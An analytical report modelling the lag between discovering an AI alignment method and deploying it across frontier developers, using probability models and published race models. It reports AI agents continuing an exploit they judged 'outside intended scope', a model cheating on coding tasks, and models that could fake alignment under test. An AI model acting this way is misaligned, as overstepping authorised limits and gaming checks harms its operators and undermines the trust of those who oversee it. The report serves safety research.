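# The lag between solving AI alignment and deploying the solution in frontier systems

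## The deadline model and the steps it leaves out

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend, even when the system is more capable than they are. The problem exists because developers don't write a modern AI model's behaviour by hand. They run an automated training process that adjusts billions of numerical settings, and the resulting behaviour is sometimes not what they wanted. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) cites the recent hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, which the evaluation organisation METR classed as misalignment. The AI agents recognised that the attack was unintended and carried on. One of them wrote that the exploit was "outside intended scope" but that the task was impossible and its peers were doing it, so it should continue.

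The larger worry is about systems far more capable than these. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that misaligned AI could become able to disempower humanity permanently. Frontier developers, the companies or state projects that train models at or near the highest current capability, are the closest to building such systems. They include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

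The simplest way to reason about the danger is a deadline model, which compares two dates. The solution date, S, is when someone first finds an alignment method that would work, even if no one has yet proven or used it. The capability date, C, is when some AI system first becomes capable enough to be dangerous if it is not aligned. In this model, the outcome is safe if S comes before C and unsafe otherwise.

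People often reason this way without naming the model. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, hold that developers "are not on track to solve the alignment problem" before the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They want an international halt to delay that arrival, though their condition for ending it is stricter than discovering a solution, since they want mitigations "developed and implemented". *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) gives a graded version of the model. McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would carry a 50% risk of existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would lower that risk by about one percentage point. On those very uncertain numbers, the problem takes some 50 years to solve, and delaying superintelligence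 by a year lowers the risk by about a point. Under these assumptions, research finished the day before superintelligence arrives reduces the risk as much as research finished decades earlier.

Deadline models all wrongly treat an alignment method as if it protected every system on the day it was discovered. Suppose someone finds a working method in March 2030 and the first dangerous system appears in June 2030. The rule classes this as "safe" because March comes before June. But the method protects no system until someone has shown that it works and built it into a real model. Every other developer close to the same capability has to do the same, all within three months.

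The deadline model leaves out the adoption lag, L, which is the time from the solution date until the solution protects every system that needs it. The effective deadline, the last date on which a discovery still helps, is the capability date minus L. If the lag in the example is one year, the effective deadline was June 2029 and the discovery came nine months late. In AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, describes a similar gap between the pace of the technology and "our ability to implement effective safeguards".

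### Four stages between discovery and protection

The lag has four parts: validation, engineering into production models, adoption by each developer that matters, and regulatory uptake.

Validation means gathering enough evidence that a method works to justify relying on it. This is harder for alignment than for most engineering, because an aligned model and a model pretending to be aligned can give the same answers under test. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, therefore argued in the AXRP podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) that developers need ways of checking a model that they do not train on, so that the results give an independent signal. One of his examples was interpretability research, which looks for evidence in a model's internal workings. He also described how validation could stall. A company has a system that is "probably fine", but a few experts remain worried,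 and holding it back costs perhaps a billion dollars a week. Further weeks of testing prove inconclusive while commercial pressure mounts. Leike also wanted outside auditors, because a developer's own staff can easily convince themselves of whatever they have an incentive to believe.

A production model is one that a developer trains with its full pipeline for release, unlike a small research model. Getting a method into one is a separate job and can be a large one. OpenAI once had a single alignment team, and half of it worked on aligning the company's most capable models, largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback (training a model on people's judgements of its answers). The basic technique already existed, but Leike told AXRP that after ChatGPT became a big product, this work spread across many other teams and came to involve probably more than a hundred people, or even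 hundreds. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international research agenda, likewise lists building a system and verifying that it works as specified under separate headings.

When one developer adopts an alignment method, that doesn't change the others' systems. How many of the others matter depends on how closely they follow the leader. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused AI development alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next closest actor would probably reach the frontier in a couple of years. Similarly, if only the leader uses a safety method, within months another developer will have an equally capable model without it. The lag therefore lasts until every developer within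 reach of dangerous capability has adopted the method.

Regulatory uptake is the point at which a law or binding standard requires the method, or requires a level of safety that only the method can deliver. The lag includes this stage only if some relevant developers would not adopt the method unprompted. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports AI professor Stuart Russell's view that safe, aligned AI is possible but will not come without regulation, because companies would have to make their systems "millions of times safer" to reach the risk levels people accept from nuclear reactors. If he is right, the lag will last at least until the law takes effect. The legal stage would add no time if cheap and effective methods spread by themselves.

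### Which stages can overlap

Validation and engineering overlap the most. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* sets out a procedure in which the developer fine-tunes a model, audits it at several points during training, looks for the cause of any warning sign, rewinds the training as far as necessary and tries again. Monitoring continues after release, and a serious warning there sends the developer back to looking for causes. In an early example, tests of partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 found the model cheating on coding tasks, and Anthropic partially corrected this by adjusting its fine-tuning. Evidence therefore accumulates while the engineering goes on, and only the final check has to wait, because it must be done on the finished production model. However, each round of retraining selects slightly for models whose problems the audits miss, so speed can weaken the evidence.

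Other developers can start work as soon as the first one publishes its solution, even if it hasn't released anything. They still have to do the engineering for their own training pipelines, and a cautious or sceptical developer may want to see validation results first. Legislators can draft a general duty of safety before any solution exists, but they need evidence that a particular method works before they write a rule that names it.

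The lag is shorter than the sum of its stages because the stages can overlap. In an invented example, validation takes 12 months, engineering nine, adoption by the other developers nine, and a general safety law 24. Done one after another, these stages take 54 months. But if engineering starts halfway through validation, it ends in month 15, and the other developers can start then and finish in month 24. If legislators start on the day of the discovery, the law also passes in month 24, so the lag is 24 months. Passing the law faster would not reduce the lag, because the other developers would still need until month 24.

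A developer can also gain time by pausing after it has built a system and before it fully deploys it. Bostrom (2026) models the best timing for superintelligence from the standpoint of people now alive. He finds that for many settings of his models, it is best to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. Such a pause lets developers do validation and engineering on a real system before most of the exposure begins. It helps only if the system is not already dangerous during the pause, and Bostrom warns that poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good.

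### Planning backwards from the capability date

If deploying an alignment solution takes time, planners have to count backwards from the date it is needed. *Implication of AI timelines on planning and solutions*, a forum post, does this with round numbers. Counting from 2021, it starts with a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a 50% chance by 2051. (Transformative AI is AI whose effect on the world rivals that of the agricultural or industrial revolution.) The post uses 2036 as the date by which the solution must be in place, because a plan based on the median date could easily be too late. It assumes five years between a "whiteboard solution", a newly sketched idea, and its implementation, which brings the deadline for the idea to 2031. It then halves the remaining time, from about 104 months to 52, to allow for the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long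 their projects will take. This moves the deadline to 2026.

In this report's terms, C is 2036, L is five years and the effective deadline is 2031. The 2026 date is an internal target that includes a safety margin. Of the 25 years between the median arrival date and that target, 15 come from choosing the cautious date, five from the lag and five from the margin. A planner who kept the median and subtracted only the lag would have aimed for 2046. Most of the post's urgency therefore comes from planning for early arrival. However, the post applies the planning fallacy only to the research, and implementation projects also overrun. If implementation took ten years instead of five, the effective deadline would be 2026, and halving the time left would put the target at around the end of 2023.

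The author chose these dates for ease of demonstration, not as forecasts, and said so again when challenged. A commenter doubted that anyone in 2026 could be confident that a method written that year would work on the systems of 2050, given how little is known about the difficulty of alignment and how machine learning behaves at larger scale. The author conceded that a 2026 solution would probably not suit a 2050 system, but said 2026 was the planned date while 2050 was only the median for AI's arrival. The commenter replied that alignment research is much harder while models are small, and that a sensible plan would include a test on something like a "dog-intelligence-level AI", even if no such system arrived by 2036.

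This objection applies to the subtraction itself, because counting back by a fixed L assumes that the lag is equally long whenever the discovery happens. If validation needs a model that is close to dangerous, it cannot begin until shortly before C, and a discovery made ten years early would go unvalidated for much of that time. McAleese gives a related reason to expect this delay: as superintelligence gets closer, researchers can be more confident that it will use the techniques they are studying. An early discovery may still help by giving researchers something to test as soon as suitable models appear, but it saves less time than the dates alone would imply.

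OpenAI made a plan like this in 2023, when it gave itself four years to solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence. In the AXRP interview, Leike said he wanted to have techniques by year two for aligning an automated alignment researcher, an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as people. The remaining work on that system would be overwhelmingly engineering, and he wanted it mostly done by year three. This left two years for what came after the initial research problems, but that is not a clean estimate of the lag, because those years included using the automated researcher to make further discoveries. The plan also depended on capable models, as the commenter described. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, was not smart enough to be much use for alignment research, and Leike expected slower progress in AI to delay both his project and the danger.

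### What "solved" can mean

Every estimate of the lag needs a starting point, and "solved" could refer to at least three. In the loosest sense, alignment is solved when somebody has the right idea. The solution date S uses this sense, so nobody can recognise S on the day. Until ideas are validated, one that will work looks much like one that will not.

A stronger sense of "solved" requires a method that has passed tests on existing models. There has been progress by this standard. Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026), written after his move to Anthropic, describes audits in which one AI agent tries to provoke a model into misbehaving and another model judges the result. Anthropic's models improved markedly on these audits between May and November 2025. Yet Leike calls this alignment "on easy mode", since people can still read and understand what the models produce. He considers the problem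 unsolved for systems whose actions people can no longer follow, and he adds that "knowing how to do it is not enough to win." Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) similarly says that more capable models have also been more aligned on several measures, but that the improvement has not kept up with the higher stakes.

Some of the current dispute over whether alignment is nearly solved comes from this choice of standard. Transformer reports that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he thinks current strategies will be enough, while Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expects much to break down once models are far beyond human ability. They also disagree about the facts, chiefly how far methods that work now will carry over to such models. But someone who counts good results on present models as a solution will date the start of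 the lag years earlier than someone who waits for evidence about superhuman ones.

The most demanding sense is justified confidence, where the evidence is good enough for people to rely on the method with the stakes at their highest. McAleese's threshold belongs here. He would call the problem solved when the total risk from the transition to superintelligence falls to something like 1 in 1,000, and a risk that low already presupposes that the method is inside the systems that matter. On his definition hardly any lag is left to measure. A lag counted from the whiteboard includes all four stages, and one counted from a well-tested method leaves out much of the validation, so two people can give very different figures for L while agreeing about every step. (Großmann rejects the search for a starting point altogether, because in his view nobody can solve alignment once and for all.)

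Justified confidence in a solution may also come too late to serve as a starting point for measuring the lag. According to Anthropic's essay, researchers are unlikely to understand alignment well enough in time, and it is "even less likely that we'll know we've succeeded". The essay predicts that developers will begin using early human-level systems anyway, under commercial pressure and with little regulation, and proposes relying on layered audits in the absence of that confidence.

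## How a lag changes the probability of success

In the deadline model, the probability of success is P(S < C), the chance that the solution date S comes before the capability date C. An adoption lag of L changes it to P(S + L < C). How much the probability drops depends on how uncertain the two dates are. The calculations below are this report's own unless a source is cited, and they use illustrative dates and rates, not forecasts.

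### Bell-curve dates

Suppose the solution date follows a bell curve centred on 2034 and the capability date follows one centred on 2036, each with a standard deviation of four years. The solution then has about a two-thirds chance of arriving within one standard deviation of 2034, between 2030 and 2038. Suppose also that the dates are independent, meaning that knowing one would give no information about the other.

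The margin between the dates, C − S, then also follows a bell curve, centred on two years. The variances (squared standard deviations) of independent quantities add, so the margin has a variance of 16 + 16 = 32 and a standard deviation of √32, or about 5.7 years. Without a lag, success requires a margin above zero. Zero lies 2/5.7 = 0.35 standard deviations below the centre, and 64% of the curve lies above it. With a three-year lag, success requires a margin above three years, which is 0.18 standard deviations above the centre, and the probability of success falls to 43%. A two-year lag puts the threshold at the centre, where the probability is 50%, so shortening the lag from three years to two raises the probability of success by about seven percentage points.

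If the margin follows a bell curve with centre m and standard deviation s, the probability of success with a lag of L is Φ((m − L)/s). Here Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point x standard deviations above its centre.

How much the lag reduces the probability of success depends heavily on s. If each date had a standard deviation of two years instead of four, the same three-year lag would cut the probability from 76% to 36%. With standard deviations of eight years, it would cut it only from 57% to 46%, because random variation in the dates would then decide most outcomes. Nobody has good data on these standard deviations. Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that no one has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides, and the spread of S depends on that.

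Because the formula depends only on the difference C − S − L, shortening the lag by a year has the same effect as finding the solution a year earlier or delaying the capability date by a year. With a three-year lag, each change raises the probability of success from 43% to 50%, though the effort needed to gain a year may differ greatly among the three. In the plain deadline model, a shorter lag has no benefit.

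A lag increases the value of solving alignment a year earlier, but only up to a point. The extra year changes the outcome only in near misses, where the margin falls short of the lag by less than a year, and these are most common when the lag equals the expected margin. In the example, where the expected margin is two years, an extra year raises the probability of success by 6.6 percentage points with no lag, 7.1 with a two-year lag and 6.9 with a three-year lag. The gain falls to 6.6 points at four years and 5.5 at six. At ten years it is only 2.6, because in most futures the margin then falls short of the lag by more than a year.

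A lag raises the value of a marginal year of earlier discovery only if L is less than 2m. If the solution is more likely to come after the capability date than before it, m is negative and any lag lowers that value. For example, with the two centres swapped (the solution in 2036, dangerous capability in 2034), a three-year lag lowers the value from 6.6 points to 4.8. Someone who thinks the solution will probably come after dangerous capability therefore can't argue that the lag makes each year of earlier discovery matter more.

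The effect of a lag is somewhat different when measured per extra piece of research instead of per year. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) modelled a problem of unknown difficulty with an uncertain due date. He assumed that the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the resources spent, so the value of one more unit of work is inversely proportional to the total work people will do before they need the solution. Using median estimates from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and counting only direct effects, he found that extra work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years was about three times as valuable as work aimed at AI arriving in the 50 years after that. When he assumed instead that work attracts more work, work aimed at the later scenario was about 1.5 times as valuable as work aimed at the earlier one.

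A lag makes the due date earlier and so reduces x. If researchers start from nothing and do one unit of work a year, a three-year lag cuts the useful total from five units to two when AI is five years away, and from 20 to 17 when it is 20 years away. The lag makes an extra unit 2.5 times as valuable in the first case and about 1.2 times as valuable in the second. It therefore strengthens the case for research aimed at early AI, unless the time left is shorter than the lag. If dangerous AI is two years away and the lag is three, no discovery can be deployed in time, and only a shorter lag or a later capability date can help.

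### Constant rates of arrival

A bell curve requires an estimate of a central date. We can instead assume that the solution has the same chance of arriving each year until it arrives, and likewise for dangerous capability. If the yearly rates are a for the solution and b for the capability, the waiting times follow exponential distributions with averages of 1/a and 1/b years.

Two standard facts give the result. A University of Arizona course note states the chance that one such event comes before another as its own rate divided by the sum of the rates, so the solution comes first with probability a/(a + b). Sheffield, in *Exponential random variables*, a set of MIT lecture slides, shows that an event with rate λ takes longer than a time t with probability e^(−λt). He also shows that the wait is memoryless: if the event has not happened yet, the remaining wait has the same distribution as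 at the start. So when the solution arrives first, the clock for dangerous capability in effect starts again from zero, and the capability stays away for the whole lag with probability e^(−bL). Multiplying the two gives

P(S + L < C) = a/(a + b) × e^(−bL).

With a = 0.15 and b = 0.10, the average wait is 6.7 years for the solution and 10 years for the capability. The probability of success without a lag is 0.15/0.25, or 60%. A three-year lag multiplies this by e^(−0.3), or 0.74, which lowers it to 44%.

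| Lag in years | Success, bell-curve dates | Success, constant rates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 60% |
| 1 | 57% | 54% |
| 2 | 50% | 49% |
| 3 | 43% | 44% |
| 4 | 36% | 40% |
| 5 | 30% | 36% |
| 6 | 24% | 33% |

The two columns are close for short lags and diverge for longer ones. Under constant rates, each year of lag removes about 9.5% of the remaining chance of success. Any lag lowers the value of a marginal year under these rates, so taking one year off a three-year lag restores about five percentage points instead of seven.

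Under the formula, the lag also limits how much faster discovery can help. Even if someone found the solution today, the probability of success would be 74% with a three-year lag and 90% with a one-year lag, because dangerous capability might arrive before the solution is deployed. To help as much as cutting the lag by one year, the discovery rate would have to rise by 31%, which brings the average discovery forward by about 1.6 years. The average has to move by more than a year because a higher rate shortens long waits the most, while many failures occur in futures where dangerous capability arrives early and the wait for discovery was already short.

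Suppose L, fixed until now, is instead zero or six years with equal probability, so that it still averages three. The probability of success is then the average of 60% and 33%, or 46%, compared with 44% for a lag of exactly three years. The average is higher because the curve flattens as the lag grows, so having no lag adds about 16 points while a six-year lag subtracts about 12. If the lag is exponentially distributed with an average of three years, the factor e^(−bL) averages 1/(1 + 3b) = 0.77, and the probability of success is again 46%.

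When the dates follow bell curves, a variable lag doesn't always have this advantage. Its variance adds to the margin's and moves the probability of success towards 50%. Varying the lag with a standard deviation of two years raises the probability from 43.0% to 43.4% if the average lag is three years, and lowers it from 57.0% to 56.6% if the average is one year. These changes are small compared with the effect of the average lag.

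### Several developers

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) distinguishes "single best-shot" problems, where one breakthrough can benefit everybody, from "weakest link" problems, where one unsafe participant endangers everybody. Its example of a weakest-link problem is disease control, since an outbreak in one place can cross borders. Discovering an alignment method is close to a best-shot problem, but deploying it everywhere is a weakest-link problem, so the lag lasts until the slowest adopter has deployed it.

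Suppose five developers each take a year on average to adopt a method, with independent exponential waits. The first finishes after an average of 1/5 of a year, because the five rates add. Exponential waits are memoryless, so the next of the remaining four takes another 1/4 of a year on average, followed by 1/3, 1/2 and finally a full year for the last one. Adoption by all five therefore takes an average of 1/5 + 1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2 + 1 ≈ 2.28 years. Engineers use the same sum for data centres where a computation has to wait for slow servers. *A Droplet Approach Based on Raptor Codes for Distributed Computing* (Severinson, Graell i Amat and colleagues, 2018) gives it for any number of servers and any average delay.

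Almost half of that time is spent waiting for the last developer after the other four have adopted the method. After one year, each developer has a 63% chance of having adopted it, but the chance that all five have is only 10%, rising to 48% after two years. Doubling the number of developers to ten raises the expected wait to only 2.9 years, because each additional developer adds less to the wait than the one before.

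With the constant rates used earlier and no other delays, the probability of success is 55% if one developer has to adopt the method and 48% if all five have to and do so independently. If a shared cause, such as a common supplier or one binding rule, made all five adopt on the same day, the average lag would go back to one year. The calculation overstates the lag for developers who are well behind the leader, because they need the method only when their own systems become dangerous. If the other four trail the leader by six months, the gap that Scher and colleagues estimated for the nearest Chinese company after an American pause, the average lag falls from 2.3 years to about 1.9.

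The slowest adopter matters much less if the first developer to reach dangerous capability determines the outcome for everyone. McAleese assumes something like this when he argues that an aligned superintelligence would be powerful enough to eliminate all further risks. The relevant lag is then the first developer's. If reaching C first is unrelated to adoption speed, that lag averages one year and the success rate is 55%. If the quickest adopter always reaches C first, the lag averages 0.2 years and the success rate is 59%. If the slowest adopter always does, the lag again averages 2.3 years and the success rate is 48%.

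Competition is a reason to fear the bad end of that range. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. A firm that puts more into speed is more likely to arrive first but has less left for safety. McAleese notes that building an unaligned superintelligence means solving one problem instead of two, so the winner of a race may be a developer that skipped the alignment work. For a developer that reaches C first by skipping adoption, the lag never ends.

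### Failed tests and repairs

A single figure for L also assumes that validation goes to plan. Suppose that each test of a method takes a time v and succeeds with probability p, and that each failure leads to repairs taking r before the next test. Let T be the expected total. The developer always spends v on a test. With probability 1 − p it then spends r on repairs and is back where it started, with T still ahead:

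T = v + (1 − p)(r + T), which gives T = v/p + r(1 − p)/p.

If a test takes six months, the repairs after each failed test take four, and half the tests succeed, validation takes 16 months on average, with 12 spent on tests and 4 on repairs. If only a quarter succeed, it takes 36 months on average, with 24 spent on tests and 12 on repairs. A plan that assumed the first test would succeed would allow only six months. Shortening each test by one month saves an average of two months when half the tests succeed and four when a quarter do.

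The formula treats p as known and constant. Sheffield's slides illustrate the danger with a conversation about a coin that has landed heads ten times in a row. Alice insists that the next toss is still fifty-fifty, and Bob replies that the run makes a faulty coin more likely. Bob's reasoning is right for an alignment method that keeps failing. Suppose researchers think p is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.2. The average is one half, but the expected number of tests is the average of 1.25 and 5, or about 3.1, instead of the 2 expected if p were known to be one half. The expected time rises from 16 months to 27. After two failures, there is a 94% chance that p is 0.2, and almost five more tests are needed on average. At that point it may be better to drop the method and go back to looking for S.

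Lowering the standard is the easiest way to raise p. Suppose a strict test has p = 0.25 and never approves a flawed method, while a lax test has p = 0.5 and sometimes does. The lax test cuts expected validation from 36 months to 16. With b = 0.10 and the rest of the lag unchanged, this raises the chance of finishing before C by about 15%. But if relying on a flawed method counts as failure, the gain disappears when more than about 13% of the methods the lax test approves are flawed. Developers could not easily tell whether the share was above that threshold. Anthropic's essay on layered audits says that a definitive solution "could easily take many years", and in effect expects developers to stop testing before any method has passed the strict test.

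### Work done before the discovery

Some implementation work doesn't depend on knowing the solution. If a share q of the work can be done before the discovery, the remaining lag is (1 − q)L. With a three-year lag, doing a third of the work early leaves two years, which raises the probability of success from 43% to 50% with bell-curve dates. Doing half early leaves 18 months and raises it to 54%. With constant rates, the probabilities are 49% with a third done early and 52% with half.

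Here q measures calendar time saved, which can be much less than the share of tasks completed. In the earlier example with overlapping stages, drafting the safety law in advance would have saved no time. The preparation may also turn out to suit the wrong method. Suppose the prepared half has an even chance of fitting the eventual solution and is otherwise useless. The probability of success is then the average of 54% and 43%, or about 48%. This risk favours work that would be useful under many solutions, such as procedures for testing models or sharing results between companies.

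Developers can also practise by deploying the methods they already have. According to Singapore AISI's research agenda, existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability. If so, part of the lag is already visible as a gap between known methods and common practice. Institutions that closed this gap now would presumably spread a future alignment solution faster, although a method for superhuman systems may raise difficulties that today's safeguards do not.

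### When the dates affect each other

All of these results treat S and C as independent. In practice, the same advances can bring both dates forward, because capable models are useful for alignment research. A positive correlation narrows the spread of the margin and makes a lag more damaging. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation of the margin falls from 5.7 years to four, and the probability of success is 69% without a lag and 40% with a three-year lag. In an extreme case, researchers can find a working method only by using models less than a year short of dangerous capability. S then comes at most a year before C, so any lag longer than a year guarantees failure, even when S comes before C, which the deadline model counts as success.

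Dependence also means that cutting a year from the lag is no longer equivalent to making the discovery a year earlier. Blomquist and colleagues describe a "safety-capability paradox", in which safety measures often require advanced capabilities and work on them can advance capabilities further. If a research programme brings the discovery forward by a year but also brings dangerous capability forward by six months, the net gain is only six months. They class testing protocols, monitoring tools and incident response as clearly separable from capability research, and technical alignment research as entangled with it. Much implementation work may therefore avoid this loss, but some won't, because they also class evaluations that need sophisticated AI reasoning as entangled.

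Shifting resources from speed to safety has the opposite effect, because it can both bring S forward and push C back. If it moved each date by a year, it would add two years to the margin and raise the probability of success under a three-year lag from 43% to 57%. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* also finds that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts resources towards speed. More competitors could therefore bring C forward and increase the number of developers that have to adopt the method.

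The capability date is also partly a policy choice. In 2022, McAleese criticized most earlier research for treating the arrival of superintelligence as fixed and inevitable. On his estimate of how fast research lowers the risk, a three-year lag lowers the probability of success by only about three percentage points, far less than in either example above, because he assumes progress is spread evenly over 50 years. He also warned that delaying superintelligence leaves humanity exposed for longer to other existential risks. Shortening the lag gains a year without adding to that exposure.

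A government might delay C only when the method isn't ready. In the bell-curve example with a three-year lag, the capability would arrive too early in 57% of futures. A one-year delay would rescue seven of those 57 points, and the rest would need longer. Rivals limit how long a delay can last. Gan's scenario allows a delay of 12 months, because the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the closest rival could draw level in roughly that time if the leader stopped advancing. The group also puts the time from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything at 18 months at full speed. Adding a year's delay gives 30 months. If validation can't start until that period begins, a three-year lag doesn't fit. (Gan replaces the single date C with a danger that builds up month by month.)

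A lag can lower the probability of success further if AI systems speed up AI research. Suppose they double the rates of both discovery and capability progress, so that a = 0.30 and b = 0.20. The probability of success in the plain deadline model, a/(a + b), stays at 60%, but with a three-year lag it falls from 44% to 33%. To get back to 44%, developers and regulators would have to halve the lag to 18 months. AI may well speed up the engineering that much, but legislation and long trials of deployed systems are harder to speed up.

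## What published race models assume about the lag

Five published models of the race between alignment and dangerous AI leave out the adoption lag. In each, safety progress starts to protect people as soon as researchers make it. Depending on the model, that progress removes the danger outright, lowers the risk of a single launch, or lowers a danger that builds up month by month, and a lag has a different effect in each case.

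### When one discovery removes the danger

A simulation built on a 2022 survey of people who follow AI risk comes closest to the plain deadline model. It starts from Joe Carlsmith's 2021 model, which multiplies the probabilities of six steps that must all occur for AI to cause a catastrophe. The simulation adds dates, which Carlsmith's model lacks, to estimate which of three events will happen first: an out-of-control AI causes a catastrophe, somebody solves alignment, or an unrelated disaster such as a pandemic occurs. It draws dates from the survey answers thousands of times and counts how often each event comes first.

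The median respondent expected an AI catastrophe between 2054 and 2057, depending on how the survey put the question, and a solution to alignment in 2060. But respondents disagreed widely, and about 20% of them put alignment first, which a comparison of the medians alone would miss. Allowing the dates to fall in either order cut the estimated risk of an out-of-control catastrophe from 9.8% to 6.7%. Solving alignment first accounts for only part of the drop, because much of the probability moved to other disasters that happened before an AI catastrophe could.

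In the simulation, alignment is a single event that reduces the risk to zero on the day it happens. The author conceded that one discrete step is probably a poor description of how alignment will go. To include a lag L, one would add it to every alignment date before checking which outcome came first. The out-of-control risk could then rise by at most 3.1 percentage points, because it would not exceed the original 9.8% even if nobody ever deployed a solution. A short lag would matter mainly for the few respondents who put the two dates very close together.

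In the simulation, moving the invention of AI from 2024 to 2070 about halved the out-of-control risk. Each year of delay raised the chance of a good outcome by about 0.1 percentage points, though the author had little confidence in this second figure. Shortening the lag by a year should help about as much, since it also gives alignment one more year relative to the catastrophe. In the bell-curve example, a year was worth about seven percentage points. The simulation's figure is much smaller because most of its futures contain no AI catastrophe for alignment to prevent, and because the survey dates are spread over many decades.

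### When the whole risk comes at launch

McAleese treats superintelligence as a "step risk", meaning that the danger comes in one spike around its creation. The size of the spike depends on how much alignment research people have done by then. With a lag of L years, it would depend on how much they had done L years earlier.

McAleese assumes a steady fall of one percentage point a year, so a lag doesn't change the value of delay. If superintelligence comes a year later, one more year of research reaches it, whether that research is new or three years old. The straight line is his guess about how several influences combine, and some of them would make a lag more harmful than the line implies. For example, the number of alignment researchers is growing. If their output doubles every five years, about a third of all the work ever done is less than three years old, and a three-year lag keeps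 that third out of the first superintelligence. Diminishing returns would make a lag less harmful, because the most recent work would add the least.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, also assumes that the AI risk comes at launch. His Phase 1 lasts until developers could deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), and Phase 2 is the pause before full deployment. He expects safety work to speed up sharply at the start of Phase 2, because researchers can then study the real system and use it to help them. In his main scenarios, risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years (3.6 months), then at 25% a year for one year, and then much more slowly. The risk is therefore about 30% below its starting level after the first 3.6 months and about 48% below it a year later.

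The best pause often ends exactly when one of these fast periods ends. If AGI could be launched today with a 5% risk of catastrophe, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* recommends waiting 3.6 months. If the risk were 20%, it recommends waiting 1.3 years. Waiting does harm in this model because people keep dying of ordinary causes, at a rate of about 2.5% a year.

Each safety improvement lowers the launch risk on the day researchers make it. If improvements reached the system after a lag of L, the pause would have to last L longer to provide the same benefit. With a lag of 3.6 months, a 3.6-month pause would end just as the first result of the burst reached the system.

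A longer lag can make the pause not worth having. Suppose that the lag is one year, so that it takes 1.3 years to collect the benefits of the first burst, and about 3% of people die in the meantime. With a starting risk of 20%, the wait still helps: an average person's chance of surviving both the wait and the launch rises from 80% to 83%. With a starting risk of 5%, it falls from 95% to 93%. (This simple comparison leaves out the paper's adjustments for quality of life and for how people value later years.)

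However, a one-year lag may be too long for Phase 2. Much of the work Bostrom has in mind for that phase changes the finished system directly, for instance by adding oversight mechanisms to its weights (the numerical settings that training produces), so it needs little further engineering. The lag matters more for methods that researchers developed on other models in Phase 1 and still have to transfer to the finished system.

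One version of the model does include validation. The developer doesn't know how dangerous the system is and runs a test each time safety work has cut the risk by another 20%. In a scenario with five years to AGI and slow progress until then, these tests lengthen the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and cut the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. In a scenario where AGI is available immediately, they shorten the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years, and the risk rises slightly, from 15.4% to 16.9%. The developer is better off in both cases because it can use the results to decide whether to launch early or wait. The time spent on validation therefore depends on the test results and can't be fixed in advance. In the model, though, the tests take no time, and a developer has to be in a position to wait. Bostrom notes that the current leader in the field is only a few months ahead.

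### When danger depends on a moving safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two firms that each choose how fast to develop AI. A shared safety threshold, which stands for the state of alignment research or the preparedness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed g. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk does not fall as the firm moves further above the threshold.

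Each firm gains from being ahead but loses everything in a disaster. If the risk of disaster is low, both firms race. If it is high, they can settle into pacing, which means advancing no faster than the threshold. At intermediate risk, either racing or pacing can be an equilibrium, and a firm that slows down alone may lose its lead. In one numerical example from this range, a leader that holds back until its rival catches up earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races immediately. Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain. But when risk rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

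The model assumes that the threshold protects firms as soon as it rises. With an adoption lag of L, firms today would have only the protection researchers had reached L earlier, so the effective threshold would be lower by g × L, where g is the rate at which the threshold rises. Firms that kept pace with the latest research would always be that far above the effective threshold. They would think they were safe while facing the same risk every month, and a disaster would become almost certain in the long run.

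Firms that knew about the lag could avoid this with one pause of length L. The protection would catch up, and they could then advance at speed g as before. But Fudenberg and Koh find that evenly matched firms will pause only up to a certain distance above the threshold. Beyond that distance, racing is better for them than waiting. A long enough lag could put them past this limit from the start, so firms that would otherwise have paused would race.

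The paper includes a lag on capabilities. In an extension, a firm's new models stay internal for a fixed time and create neither profit nor danger until the firm deploys them. A longer deployment lag makes pacing harder at middling levels of risk, because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival notices. It would also give developers time to apply safety methods. If the deployment lag were as long as the adoption lag, the firm would release each model with the protection that researchers had worked out by the time it built the model. This holds only if internal models are harmless.

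### When safety knowledge lowers a monthly hazard

Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* treats training a stronger model as dangerous in itself, because nobody yet knows the model's properties. It also counts the danger of having a model in use, which grows with the time spent at each level of capability. Together these two dangers make up the hazard, the chance per month that humans irreversibly lose control of AI, given that this has not happened yet.

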